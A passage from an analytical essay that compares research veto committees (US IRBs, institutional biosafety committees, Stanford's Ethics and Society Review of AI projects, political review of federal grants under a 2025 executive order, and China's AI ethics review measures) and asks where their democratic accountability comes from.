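American universities already have two kinds of committee that can stop a colleague's research. IRBs review studies on people, and institutional biosafety committees review work with engineered genetic material. Sahoo and colleagues cite IRBs as a precedent for their own committee. Both kinds of committee have worked under federal rules since the 1970s, long enough to show how a university's own accountability affects the committees it appoints.

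### How an IRB gets its veto

IRBs follow the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments share. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the wording in its *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). IRBs have a veto because federal funding depends on their approval. A university that wants federal support for research on people must promise in writing to follow the rule and certify that an IRB has approved each study. The research may not start until the agency receives the certificate.

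Each board needs at least five members, including at least one who works mainly in science, one who works mainly outside it, and one who has no tie to the university, personally or through immediate family. The same person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider, so on a five-member board the other four may be scientists on the university's payroll. The membership rules set no terms of office and let the university choose the members. At the University of Tampa, the provost appoints the board after consulting the executive council of the faculty senate, according to the university's *IRB Composition* page.

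An IRB can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give the researcher written reasons and a chance to respond. University officials may block a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not authorize one without its approval. Sahoo and colleagues want the same protection from administrators for their committee. But a provost who cannot reverse a refusal could still decline to reappoint the members who voted for it, and the federal membership rules would not prevent that.

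The default rule favours refusal. Approval takes a majority of the members present, so a study cannot go ahead if the vote is tied or the board never votes. Hemminki's (2016) four-country comparison, *Research ethics committees in the regulation of clinical research*, found that the United States set no deadline for decisions, while England and Finland had limits of two and three months for drug trials. The rule for low-risk studies instead favours approval, because a single reviewer may approve a study on the board's behalf but only a full meeting may refuse it.

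Elected government keeps a limited override. The head of a federal agency decides whether the rule covers an activity and may waive the rule for particular studies or whole classes of research, normally after publishing a notice. An agency can therefore exempt a study from the board's review, but the rule has no ordinary procedure for researchers to request this.

### Why most AI research never reaches an IRB

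The Common Rule covers research on human subjects, meaning living people whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using identifiable private information about them. A team that trains a drone to recognise vehicles in simulated footage has no human subjects. A team that trains a face-recognition system on photographs from public websites may have none either, because information counts as private only if people could reasonably expect that nobody was recording them or that it would not become public. The rule also exempts later research on identifiable data that are already publicly available. It doesn't count intelligence and defence operations as research, and it usually doesn't apply to companies that take no federal money for the work.

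Even when an AI project has human subjects, the board has to leave out most of what worries critics of military AI, because in weighing risks it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Suppose a laboratory asks twenty students to walk past a camera to test software that identifies people by their gait. The IRB would check that the students had agreed and that the laboratory would store the recordings safely. Its remit would not cover the chance that a police force might later use the software to pick out protesters.

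There is a good democratic reason for this instruction. The example that the rule gives of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, and a board that could refuse a study because its findings might change a policy would be settling political questions in private. IRBs can manage with thin authorisation partly because the regulation keeps them to a narrow question. A committee that judged the military or social uses of AI would be answering the question that IRBs must leave alone, so it could not simply borrow their authority. (Stanford has a separate faculty panel that considers harm to society from AI projects.)

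The people an IRB protects also have a veto over their own participation. Researchers normally need each subject's informed consent, and a subject may withdraw at any time without penalty, although a board can waive consent for some low-risk studies. If an IRB approves a study it should have refused, a well-informed subject can still say no. Nobody asks for consent from the people a surveillance system will track, so a committee reviewing such a system would have to protect them without that second safeguard.

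### The charge of censorship

Some academics object to IRBs as a form of censorship. Hamburger (2004), in *The New Censorship*, compares the boards to the Star Chamber, which required a licence for every book and pamphlet in seventeenth-century England. He argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government license conduct and products, such as drugs, but not speech or the press. Under the IRB rules in 2004, a professor needed permission even to ask people about their political opinions.

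Hamburger thinks the licensing system escapes notice more easily because the government makes its support conditional on universities running it, rather than forcing individuals to get a licence, and because the government appeals to a moral aim that most people share. If he is right, this arrangement also weakens accountability. The agency can say that the university's board refused the study, and the university can say that federal rules required it to have a board.

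Two later books criticize IRBs more broadly. Carl Schneider, a law professor, argues in *The Censor's Hand* that IRBs do more harm than good by delaying and deterring valuable research, and that they lack clear rules and answer to hardly anyone. The historian Zachary Schrag describes in *Ethical Imperialism* how officials with medical experiments in mind extended the rules to interviews and surveys, despite social scientists' objections.

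A recent lawsuit makes the same complaint. According to *Silencing Scholarship* (2025) from the New Civil Liberties Alliance (NCLA), the University of Tennessee's IRB barred Idil Issak, a doctoral student in anthropology, from researching the abuse of domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates, although the research consisted only of interviews. NCLA, a legal group that Hamburger founded, supports the student, so this is one side's account. Interviews can also cause harm, since a worker who describes an abusive employer could suffer badly if the notes leaked.

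Defenders of IRBs point to what researchers did without them. In the Tuskegee study, which began in the early 1930s, researchers followed untreated syphilis in black men in Alabama. They misled the men into thinking the research was free treatment. When penicillin became generally available, they neither gave it to the men nor told them about it. The study ended only after the *New York Times* exposed it in 1972. Carreira (2026), in *Ethical Opinions in Research Ethics Committees*, says that this exposure led directly to the national commission whose Belmont Report set out the principles behind the present rules. The US Public Health Service had run the study for forty years under a succession of elected presidents. An independent board with a veto might have protected the men better than this formal accountability to voters did.

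Hamburger accepts that research can injure and kill, but he says the government could have chosen remedies that did not involve licensing and were more proportionate to the danger. He also quotes a different defence of the boards, from a 2001 report by the American Association of University Professors, which usually defends academic freedom. The association said that scholars have no right to unconditional federal money and that the government may ask for assurances about safety just as it asks for peer review. Hamburger answers that choosing which projects to fund is different from setting up a licensing system for everybody on campus.

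The lesson of Tuskegee is convincing for experiments that can injure people who do not understand them, but much less so for conversations between adults. The 2018 version of the Common Rule partly reflects this difference. It no longer counts oral history, biography and journalism about particular people as research. It also exempts surveys and interviews if the researcher's records do not identify participants, or if disclosing their answers would not reasonably put them at risk. Many of the political questions that troubled Hamburger would no longer need full review.

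### What the outside members do

Only one member of an IRB, the unaffiliated member, must come from outside the university. Some surveys put the average board at 15 people or more, which would give a single outsider less than 7% of the votes. The National Academies' *Increasing the Role of the Public in Research Oversight* reports that national bodies recommended in 2001 and 2003 that members of the public fill at least a quarter of the seats. Hemminki found that England required a third. An American board can also meet without its unaffiliated member. A valid meeting must include a nonscientist, but that person can be a university employee.

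For *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 board meetings at large medical research centres and interviewed 15 community members and 152 other members and staff. Chairs rarely made a community member the primary reviewer, who leads the discussion of a proposal, and community members were hesitant about the role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members in the same position. They spoke up much more when they had no assigned role, mostly about what the consent form told patients. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members provided a nonscientist's view of the study more than they represented a community.

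Most scientists on these boards are quiet too. In *The Silent Majority*, Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012) studied meetings at eight of the 25 academic medical centres that receive the most NIH funding. Chairs and primary reviewers contributed a lot to the discussion of each proposal, and the other members contributed little. Outsiders therefore lose influence partly because of how boards divide the work. Making them primary reviewers more often would probably help, if they were trained for it.

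A survey at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gives a more favourable picture. *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH* covered 28 nonscientists (89% replied) and 135 scientists (62% replied). Nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists thought their main duty was to review the consent form. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that they also said they contributed actively and that other members listened to them, and contrasts them with outsiders at academic health centres who felt unprepared and not respected. These are members' own impressions, and the favourable ones come from about 25 people at a single institution.

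Long service does not seem to solve the problem. Relias Media's *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect* describes a 2003 study in which Sengupta and Lo interviewed 32 lay members who had served more than eight years on average, longer than Sahoo and colleagues would allow without a break. Some still reported intimidation or disrespect, and they wanted more training. A term limit would have removed many of them without changing how scientists treated their successors.

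Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, gathered 38 studies from around the world, 16 of them solely about the United States. Lay members concentrated on consent forms and relied heavily on the scientists for everything else. One study compared nonscientists on review boards with members of community advisory boards, which advise researchers on behalf of a local population. The nonscientists thought they had no expertise, whereas the advisory board members considered themselves experts on their own community. This suggests that people may speak more confidently when they represent a community than when their only qualification is that they are not scientists. But few studies measure whether membership changes a board's decisions, so there is less evidence about members' influence than about their participation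 in discussion.

Tumilty and colleagues also found that boards recruit lay members unsystematically and often end up with people close to the university, such as retired doctors and scientists. *Community Member's Perspective* (Butcher 2020) gives a first-hand example. Butcher, a retired professor of medicine, had represented scientists on IRBs for 25 years. He became a community member of the IRB at Ochsner, a Louisiana medical institution where he had once worked, after talking to his own physician, who headed the board. He was well qualified and wanted to protect patients, but nobody in the community had chosen him.

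For *Convene, represent, deliberate?*, Douglas-Jones interviewed 18 members of stem cell and ethics committees on three campuses. The committees reviewing embryonic stem cell research copied the IRB model, though mostly without a legal requirement. Only one interviewee described himself as a layperson. He had two degrees from the university, and a friend had invited him to join its stem cell committee. The friend told him that reservations were welcome, but that the research was allowable within bounds and the committee's job was to discuss those bounds. He thought an ideal process would also ask people in churches and clubs, which the committee did not do.

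A board can also block research that a community wants. *Challenges and recommendations to improve institutional review boards' review of community-engaged research* describes a San Francisco project in which university researchers and residents of an inner-city neighbourhood planned to study the sale of single cigarettes by having residents try to buy them. The university's IRB refused to approve the study, and having an outsider on the board gave residents no power to overrule the refusal. Tribal governments are in a stronger position because the Common Rule leaves tribal law in force. The Navajo Nation, for example, uses its own law to control research on its people.

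### Biosafety committees and their minutes

Biosafety committees let the public see more. They date from the NIH Guidelines of 1976, which govern research with recombinant DNA, meaning genetic material that scientists have cut and joined in the laboratory. A university that takes NIH money for such research must appoint a committee, and many experiments cannot begin without its approval. The guidelines require at least two members from outside the university to represent the surrounding community. They also encourage open meetings where privacy and commercial secrets allow. (Cambridge, Massachusetts, made its own demands on the committees of local universities.)

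For decades, people had to request the committees' minutes to read them. A committee member Douglas-Jones interviewed in 2013 said that universities called their ethics, animal care and biosafety committees open and accessible, "but try finding it". He wanted more transparency but saw a possible security risk. An administrator on another campus said the stem cell committee there did not publish its members' names because of death threats, or something like them, in its early days.

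Under its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH now publishes the roster of every active registered committee, with each member's name and role, and expects universities to post the approved minutes of every meeting held on or after 1 June 2025. Universities may first make any redactions the rules allow. Minutes of earlier meetings remain available on request.

The published minutes give outsiders facts they could not easily get before. Michigan State University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting minutes* (2025) list six members as present in July and seven as absent. At Nova Southeastern University (2025), the committee found that one application omitted how much of a gene-carrying virus the laboratory would produce, and approved it by six votes to none on condition of changes. A count of refusals would not show that the committee had asked for these changes.

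Universities still control what they release. Virginia Tech held an open meeting in autumn 2025, but its procedure for posting minutes includes a review by its lawyers. The committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) noted that it could remove project titles to protect trade and patent secrets or campus and national security, and that it did not have to post anything about research outside the NIH Guidelines.

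Open committee meetings have not attracted many members of the public. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) record that nobody from the public asked to attend in July, and the university recorded the same in September. This is unsurprising for a short online meeting about laboratory procedures. Posted minutes are probably more useful, since a journalist or a worried neighbour can read them months later, when something has gone wrong.

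Universities were still posting biosafety committee minutes in 2026. Kansas State University's *IBC Meeting Minutes* page lists a meeting for every month from June 2025 to March 2026. Portland State University posts minutes for July 2026 just below a statement that its committee has not met in 2026, so the public record depends on universities keeping their pages up to date.

IRB minutes would be at least as informative as those of biosafety committees if published. The Common Rule requires them to record attendance, votes, the reasons for rejecting research or requiring changes to it, and a summary of any controversy, but it gives only federal officials access to them. The biosafety committees show that universities can publish such material without halting research, although IRBs would have to remove more personal and medical information first.

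### Whom the university answers to

Sahoo and colleagues hope that a committee can gain legitimacy from a university that is already accountable to someone. How far this works depends on the university. Michigan's voters elect the trustees of Michigan State University, so a chain of appointments links voters to its biosafety committee. At many private universities, the trustees choose their own successors without a public vote. Even in Michigan the chain is long, and a biosafety committee's vote seems very unlikely to decide a statewide election.

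The university also has its own interests in the board's decisions. Hemminki found that institutional liability was an important concern for American boards but not for those in England or Finland. Liability gives American boards a reason to be cautious, while grants and friendships are reasons to be lenient. Klitzman (2011), in *Members of the Same Club*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions, and reported that board members may want to help a colleague or compete with one. The Common Rule bars members from reviewing a project in which they have a conflict of interest, but it cannot remove the university's own interest in its income and reputation. One member told Douglas-Jones that there was a lot of emphasis on protecting the scientists and on keeping "things from going public".

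A board may not belong to the university where the research takes place. Since 2020, a federally supported study at several American institutions has normally had to rely on a single IRB, which the funding agency names or the lead institution proposes. A board in California, or one run by a private company, may therefore review research on a patient in Ohio. Any accountability the Ohio hospital has to its own community does not extend to a board that someone else appointed. Around 2010, according to Hemminki, the United States had about 4,500 boards, of which about 30 were private and large.

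Federal agencies have more control over IRBs than trustees or neighbours do. They can inspect the records, restrict a university's licence to run studies under the rule and withhold money, and they answer to an elected president and to Congress. This control works mainly against boards that are too lenient. A researcher whose study a board has wrongly refused can respond to the board, and at some universities can appeal. An older survey that the National Academies describe found that only about half of the boards had provisions for appeal.

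An IRB thus gets little democratic accountability from its university and more from the federal rules that the university must follow to receive grants. A veto committee that a university set up on its own initiative would have only the little accountability that the university provides.

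## Vetoes attached to research funding: a Stanford faculty panel and US political appointees

A committee can also get its power from the research funder. A funder can attach conditions to its money without a new law, and can do so before the work starts, when researchers can still change the design. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, call funding a rare moment of leverage at Stanford, where most AI research goes ahead without IRB review.

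Sahoo and colleagues hope that a veto committee could get legitimacy from a funding agency as well as a university. Stanford professors review AI projects that a university institute wants to fund, and US political appointees now review grants that federal agencies want to make.

### How Stanford's review works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began around 2020 as a condition of grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. It considers harm to society, which IRBs have to leave aside. A project goes through six steps:

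1. The researchers attach a statement to their grant application, often about a page long. It describes the project's risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world, and explains which design decisions will reduce them.
2. The institute judges scientific merit as usual and sends the panel only the proposals it would like to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from the same broad field and one from a different field. They write comments and score their level of concern from 1 to 5. The researchers receive the comments, unsigned, but not the score.
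4. The panel meets to discuss the projects that worry it most. It recommends some projects straight away and asks other researchers to respond.
5. Those researchers write to the panel's chairs or meet them, sometimes more than once, until they have a plan the panel can accept. If they never reach one, the panel can recommend against funding.
6. The institute receives the recommendation, makes the final decision and releases the money.

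The requirement to name design decisions came from experience. In early statements, researchers often listed a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

The panel only advises on whether a project is funded, because the institute kept the final decision. It has more control over timing, since the institute does not release a grant until the review is complete. The panel could therefore hold up a project without recommending against it, by never finishing the review, although the institute could presumably end the arrangement.

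The panel had about fifteen members, all Stanford faculty, from departments including computer science, medicine, anthropology and philosophy. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community stakeholders an obvious limitation. They do not explain who picked the panellists, how long they serve or who can remove them. One co-author, a dean, stayed out of the data analysis because she or he supervised some of the panellists and some of the researchers under review.

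Bernstein and colleagues do ask who gets to decide what is ethical, and why. Their answer is to fill the panel with respected professors from across the campus, so that a researcher who dislikes a decision can at least see that reputable people made it. This may persuade other professors. It does not meet Dahl's objection to guardians, and it offers nothing to people outside Stanford who might bear the harm. Stanford is also a private university, so its panel lacks even the long chain that connects Michigan's voters to a biosafety committee. (Germany's main research funder lets researchers elect its reviewers, which at least gives the reviewers a constituency.)

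### The first 41 proposals

In its first year the panel reviewed proposals for six large grants and 35 smaller "seed" grants. It sent all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) back to the researchers at least once, and three of the seed proposals more than once. It eventually recommended all 41.

That record does not show that the panel would approve any project put to it. A panel that refused one project in twenty on average would still have about a 12% chance ($0.95^{41} \approx 0.12$) of reviewing 41 projects without refusing any. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several of the projects it reviewed.

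The review's effect on project design is easier to see. Lead researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. Among those the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67%. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, four could point to a specific change, and one of them had rebuilt the project around privacy. Six more expected an effect but had barely started work. Another team might have collected its data differently, but it had already finished collecting them.

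These figures probably make the review look somewhat better than it was, because a few researchers had applied to the programme partly for its ethics review, and nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand. On the other hand, the survey left out the large grants, all of which the panel had sent back. Every respondent was willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if the funder required it, so a voluntary service would have lost them.

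Two seed projects raised the kind of danger that Sahoo and colleagues worry about. One team planned AI models for analysing images of the Earth. It acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use them for mass surveillance, but argued that such governments already had enough data to build their own. Panellists replied that naming a malicious use did nothing to prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious users would find other datasets more attractive. They then passed the project without asking for a response.

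The other team was developing a way to sense stress in workers, which an oppressive employer or government could use to monitor them. Here the panel did ask for specific safeguards. In their reply, the researchers addressed data protection but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. The panel accepted their promise to explain the project's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project.

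That promise might influence other engineers, but it doesn't restrict a buyer. Under Sahoo and colleagues' design, the stress sensor would be reviewed again at the licensing stage. Stanford's panel planned only to look at an annual update in the researchers' report to the institute. A review at the funding stage can still change a project, but reviewers often can't yet know who will use the result.

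### Whether the panel should be able to refuse

Most of the surveyed researchers thought the panel should have the power to reject an especially problematic proposal, and none disagreed more than slightly. In the interviews, 11 agreed to some degree, though five of them stressed that researchers should first have a chance to revise their plans.

Engineers were more doubtful. One did not want grant decisions to depend on a weighted score of scientific merit and social good. Another thought that an ethically troubling technology needs more research because somebody will develop it anyway.

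A medical researcher raised the problem of accountability. The researcher assumed that an IRB would be in real trouble if it approved too many experiments that turned out to be harmful, but that the Stanford panel would face no such consequences. This made it unclear how much authority the panel should have.

The panel had approved every project in the survey, so none of the answers reflected the experience of being refused. Nobody surveyed the workers whose stress the sensor would measure, either.

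Bernstein and colleagues argue that the panel does not threaten academic freedom, because researchers can seek money elsewhere. This is a good defence of a condition on one institute's grants. They acknowledge that it weakens as more funders adopt the same condition. It would fail if one funder paid for most of a field. A funding veto therefore needs more democratic authority when researchers have fewer other funders to turn to.

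Outsiders can see little of how the panel decides. Stanford gives applicants links to example statements but asks them not to pass these on, because the researchers who wrote them did not want them made public. Bernstein and colleagues think the panel should publish its principles and guidelines. That would help, but without cases, readers could not tell how strictly the panel applies them.

The plan in 2021 was to extend the review to fields such as bioengineering, elections and sustainability. Bernstein and colleagues also hoped that other universities would adopt it, and some companies had expressed interest. There is little public evidence of how far the review had spread by 2026. The first-year figures describe a pilot, and the panel may work differently today.

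### Political appointees and federal grants

American science agencies have long relied on peer review, in which independent scientists assess applications and the agency's staff mostly follow their advice. On 7 August 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14332, which changes who has the last word. Under the Federal Register's text, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (2025), the head of each agency must put a senior appointee in charge of reviewing discretionary grants, meaning grants that the agency chooses to make rather than owes under a formula. A senior appointee is somebody the president has appointed or another senior official in a political post. The order gives these appointees and their delegates several opportunities to stop a project:

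- Before an agency invites applications, an appointee must approve the announcement.
- Before the agency makes an award, an appointee or delegate must discuss the applications with the peer reviewers or the agency's staff. The award has to be consistent with the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest.
- Once a year, appointees review existing grants for progress and for consistency with the agency's priorities.
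- The agency can end a grant "for convenience", including when the work no longer advances its priorities, even if the researcher has done nothing wrong.

The order also directs agencies, where practicable, to bar researchers from drawing general grant funds for a specific project without new authorisation. A university can therefore win a grant and hire staff but still need permission to spend the money. The Stanford review has no comparable requirement once funds are released.

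The order allows peer review to continue as long as its recommendations "remain advisory". Federal peer reviewers therefore have a similar formal role to Stanford's panel, since both advise a funder who decides. They differ in how often the funder follows their advice. The order forbids appointees to "routinely defer" to reviewers and requires them to use their own judgement. At least one expert in the field must review each scientific grant, but that expert can be the agency's own programme officer.

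The grounds for refusal are broad. Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities". They may not support racial preferences, the denial that human sex is binary, illegal immigration, or any other initiative that compromises public safety or promotes "anti-American values". An appointee could apply the last phrase to much of history or social science. The order doesn't require appointees to give refused applicants reasons or to publish a list of refusals, and it provides no appeal. Researchers, however, must justify in writing each request to draw money.

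Appointees have no fixed terms, and the president or the agency head can generally dismiss them. By design, this gives them almost no independence from the administration.

### The democratic case for the order

The argument for political review is that taxpayers provide the money and elect the president. The president's appointees answer to the president for how agencies spend it, while voters cannot remove a peer reviewer. The order states that the government "holds tax revenue in trust for the American people" and calls for greater accountability. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump signs order to boost federal oversight of grantmaking* quotes a White House fact sheet that promised "more rigorous evaluation by political appointees and subject matter experts".

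The order also criticizes the old system. It says that outsiders cannot reproduce many federally funded results, and that applicants who can afford lawyers and technical experts are more likely to win grants. It criticizes the NIH for funding risky virus research at a laboratory in Wuhan, China, which it describes as the likely source of the COVID-19 pandemic. The origin of the pandemic is disputed, but the example still illustrates why scientists in the same field should not be the only ones who decide whether the public pays for an experiment that could endanger millions of people.

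Dahl's argument against rule by guardians supports this part of the order, because peer reviewers have no special standing to decide how much the country should spend on cancer research and how much on particle physics.

But the order goes beyond broad priorities and lets appointees decide individual grants. Suppose Congress and the president have agreed to fund cancer research, and two laboratories propose different ways to study the same tumour. The choice between them depends largely on scientific evidence. An appointee who overrules the reviewers adds little democratic control, because hardly any voter has a view on the choice, but gains a chance to reward friends or punish a university.

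An election is also a weak check on decisions this small, because one vote has to cover every issue. Trump is in his second term and cannot run for president again, so voters can punish only his party's later candidates.

### Objections from scientists

Scientific organisations objected mainly to partisan control. Writing for a federation of biological societies, Seger (2025) called the order the latest attempt to subvert peer review in *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who once served on NIH advisory committees, later objected to a related plan for an "ideologically driven" board. "I don't think peer review at the NIH is broken," he told Mogensen in *What a Trump order to put political appointees in charge*.

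Caplan's objection is strongest where the grounds for refusal are vague and the reasons secret, because nobody can then tell a judgement about the national interest from a political favour. It is weaker against political control as such, because peer reviewers also have interests, including loyalty to established methods and colleagues, and the order calls for agencies to spread money more widely instead of favouring "repeat players". But an administration could do that by changing the published scoring rules for everyone, without screening individual applications for their politics.

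The American Council on Education's *Senate Spending Bill Would Temporarily Block OMB's Federal Grants Overhaul* reports that more than 60 higher education associations warned that a proposed rule to carry out the order would create significant uncertainty. If the government can terminate a laboratory's grant for convenience, the laboratory may avoid long projects or subjects that the next administration might dislike.

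### Courts and agencies

Court rulings on research funding have been mixed. In August 2025, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that a judge had restored grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, and that the Supreme Court had allowed cuts at the NIH to proceed. That November, a judge temporarily stopped the administration from fining the University of California or cutting its federal funding, finding that the White House was running a pressure campaign that violated the First Amendment and several laws (AIP, 2025).

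Those cases concern cuts and threats against particular institutions, not the order's procedure for reviewing new awards. Courts may find that procedure harder to supervise, because an applicant whom an appointee turns down cannot show lost funding or a broken agreement, as a university that loses an existing grant can. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

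The Biophysical Society (2025) reported that the NIH had adopted a unified funding strategy in November, with the stated aim of making its award decisions clearer and more consistent. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research in American universities, later proposed new grant rules that included similar powers to terminate awards.

The largest move came in May 2026, when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, proposed turning its guidance on grants into a binding regulation, the *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). The law firm Akin Gump notes that the proposal partly implements the 2025 order, would require senior political appointees to review discretionary grants, and would leave agencies little room to interpret the rules. Vergano (2026), in *White House proposes new rules giving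 political appointees final say*, reported that the regulation would make the review of research grants opaque.

The public could comment on the proposal, which it couldn't do on the executive order. Song's *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* (2026) reported nearly 500,000 comments, including one physicist's warning that limits on international collaboration would make the United States "step aside". The American Occupational Therapy Association's *Congress delays implementation of OMB proposal to dramatically alter federal research funding* cited an estimate that 95% of the comments opposed the proposal. People with grants to lose had the most reason to write, so the comments don't measure public opinion as a poll would. Still, OMB has to consider them before it issues a final rule, and opponents were already threatening to sue, according to Roll Call's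 *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026).

### Congress as a rival source of authority

Congress, like the president, is elected and has a claim over grants. It decides how much money each agency gets and what the money is for, and in 2026 it used that power to delay the rule.

In August, the Senate voted 90–6 for a short-term spending bill that included a delay to the OMB grantmaking rule (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Blocking OMB Grantmaking Rule*). The House passed the bill 370–48 on 1 September, and the president signed it. It blocks the rule, and any rule "substantially similar" to it, until 11 December 2026.

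These majorities exaggerate the opposition to political review, because the same bill kept the whole government open. In June, House Republicans had rejected two amendments that would have blocked the proposal (Zhang, 2026, *Congress Delays OMB Grantmaking Rule with Stopgap Funding Bill*). Opposition was clearer in the Senate, where all the Democrats asked OMB to withdraw the rule completely and Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Appropriations Committee, asked it to withdraw several sections.

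The delay also left the 2025 order in force. The accounting firm BDO points out in *More Than a Funding Extension* that the bill does not automatically suspend executive orders on grants or stop agencies from using their existing powers. NOTUS, a news site, reported a similar view, that the proposed rule would largely codify what the administration was already doing.

Later in September, the administration came close to creating a veto committee in the strict sense. Mogensen described reported plans for another executive order that would require an appointed committee to approve NIH grants. Its members would reportedly include OMB director Russell Vought and NIH director Jay Bhattacharya. The NIH has a budget of more than $40 billion, so this committee would have had far more power than any university board.

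Collins wrote to both men that the plan would undermine the purpose of the delay, and that the administration should send Congress a bill if it wanted to reform the NIH. The White House dropped the order the next day, a person familiar with the matter told Roll Call (*White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview*, 2026). The order could still come back in a different form, according to *Trump administration backing off NIH grant order amid pushback* (Lim, Everett and Talcott, 2026).

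The episode partly supports the claim that a funding agency can supply accountability. An elected senator with influence over the NIH's budget objected publicly, and the administration retreated within days. No comparable official could have stopped Stanford's panel. Yet Collins was defending the independence of scientific judgement against another branch of elected government. Placing a committee in a public agency doesn't settle which elected officials it should obey when they disagree.

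The timing of the delay reduced voters' influence over the decision. Mary Feeney, a professor who had led a large NSF programme under President Biden, suggested to NOTUS that a short delay suited Republicans facing re-election in November. Collins could claim credit for the deal during a difficult campaign, and the final decision would come after the election. By early December, none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block, according to the campaign page *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*. Vought had said that OMB would not put the rule into effect before 1 January.

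### What this means for AI grants

The 2025 order mentions AI once, in a complaint that the NSF "gave millions to develop AI-powered social media censorship tools". Supporters of such projects would be more likely to call them tools for detecting misinformation. An appointee now has a reason to refuse these projects because of their subject, even if peer reviewers rank them highly.

By mid-April 2026 the NSF had awarded 613 grants in the fiscal year, about 20% of the usual number at that point, worth about a third of the usual amount. APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026) took the figures from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants. The drop affected every NSF directorate, including the one that funds computer science. These totals don't separate the effect of political review from other possible causes, such as budget disputes, or show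 how many AI projects an appointee refused.

The order could also work against the safeguards that Stanford's panel encourages. The panel worried most often about harm to particular groups, which it raised in 11 of the 35 seed projects, and researchers often promised to include a wider range of people in their data or tests. One team with a large project on AI tutors promised to test its system with diverse groups of students. If the team recruited those students partly by race and then applied for federal money, an appointee might treat the recruitment as a forbidden racial preference and refuse to fund the project.

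Political review of grants leaves a larger gap for military AI. The order covers grants and similar assistance, so it does not apply to an ordinary contract to build a targeting system. Even when the Defense Department uses a grant, the appointee's job is to advance the president's priorities, which may include the weapon. The foreign civilians who might be its targets have no vote in American elections and no seat on the Stanford panel.

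## China's compulsory ethics committees for AI research

China requires ethics review whoever pays for the research, whereas American IRBs' veto power comes from federal funding. Since December 2023, Chinese universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do ethically sensitive AI research have had to either set up a committee that can reject it or commission another body to review it. China added further measures specifically for AI in 2026.

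The committees have many of the safeguards that Sahoo and colleagues recommend, including fixed terms, members from outside the organisation, written reasons for decisions and a host institution that answers to a higher authority. That authority is a one-party state whose leaders do not face competitive elections, so China is a good case for studying what these safeguards achieve without such elections.

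### Two sets of measures

Officials rather than legislators wrote China's 2023 rules on ethics committees, although the measures containing them cite a national law on scientific progress. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the measures as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Ten bodies issued them, including the ministries of science, education and industry and a committee of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party body, had agreed to the measures, according to the official covering notice, 科技部's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023).

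Review covers research on people and animals, and any other work that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. A team that trains a drone on simulated footage could therefore need approval in China, though no IRB would examine its work.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued the AI measures in April 2026. The measures refer back to the 2023 rule, which requires an organisation to have a committee only if its research involves "sensitive" ethical areas. Neither set of measures defines these areas. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, an unofficial translation with commentary, describes the requirement more broadly, as applying to every organisation developing AI.

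Organisations without an adequate committee and developers who work alone must use an outside service centre. Provincial authorities or ministries can set up these centres within existing organisations, and supervise them.

Neither text mentions weapons. The 2023 measures say only that people should handle matters of national security and state secrets properly and lawfully. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, by a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists the bodies responsible for the AI measures, and none of them is military. The committees are a precedent for vetoes over AI research in general, but a weak one for military projects.

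### From application to decision

Suppose a food-delivery company wants to develop a system that assigns orders to riders and sets their delivery times. The project head applies to the company's ethics committee with a plan that covers the algorithms, data, funding and intended users. The application also needs an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan.

An August 2025 draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), would have required the risk assessment to cover misuse and abuse as well as intended use. The final version, in Geopolitechs' translation, refers only to the technology's expected application. A project head could therefore comply without considering how a buyer might misuse the system. Stanford's panel also had trouble getting researchers to answer that question.

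The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, and can extend the deadline in complex cases. Its remit is far wider than an IRB's. Members assess whether the project has scientific and social value and whether the benefits justify the risks. They also assess whether the system is fair, controllable, explainable and traceable, and whether it protects privacy. For the delivery system, fairness would include avoiding "algorithmic exploitation", which according to Geopolitechs already concerns Chinese regulators of ride-hailing and delivery platforms.

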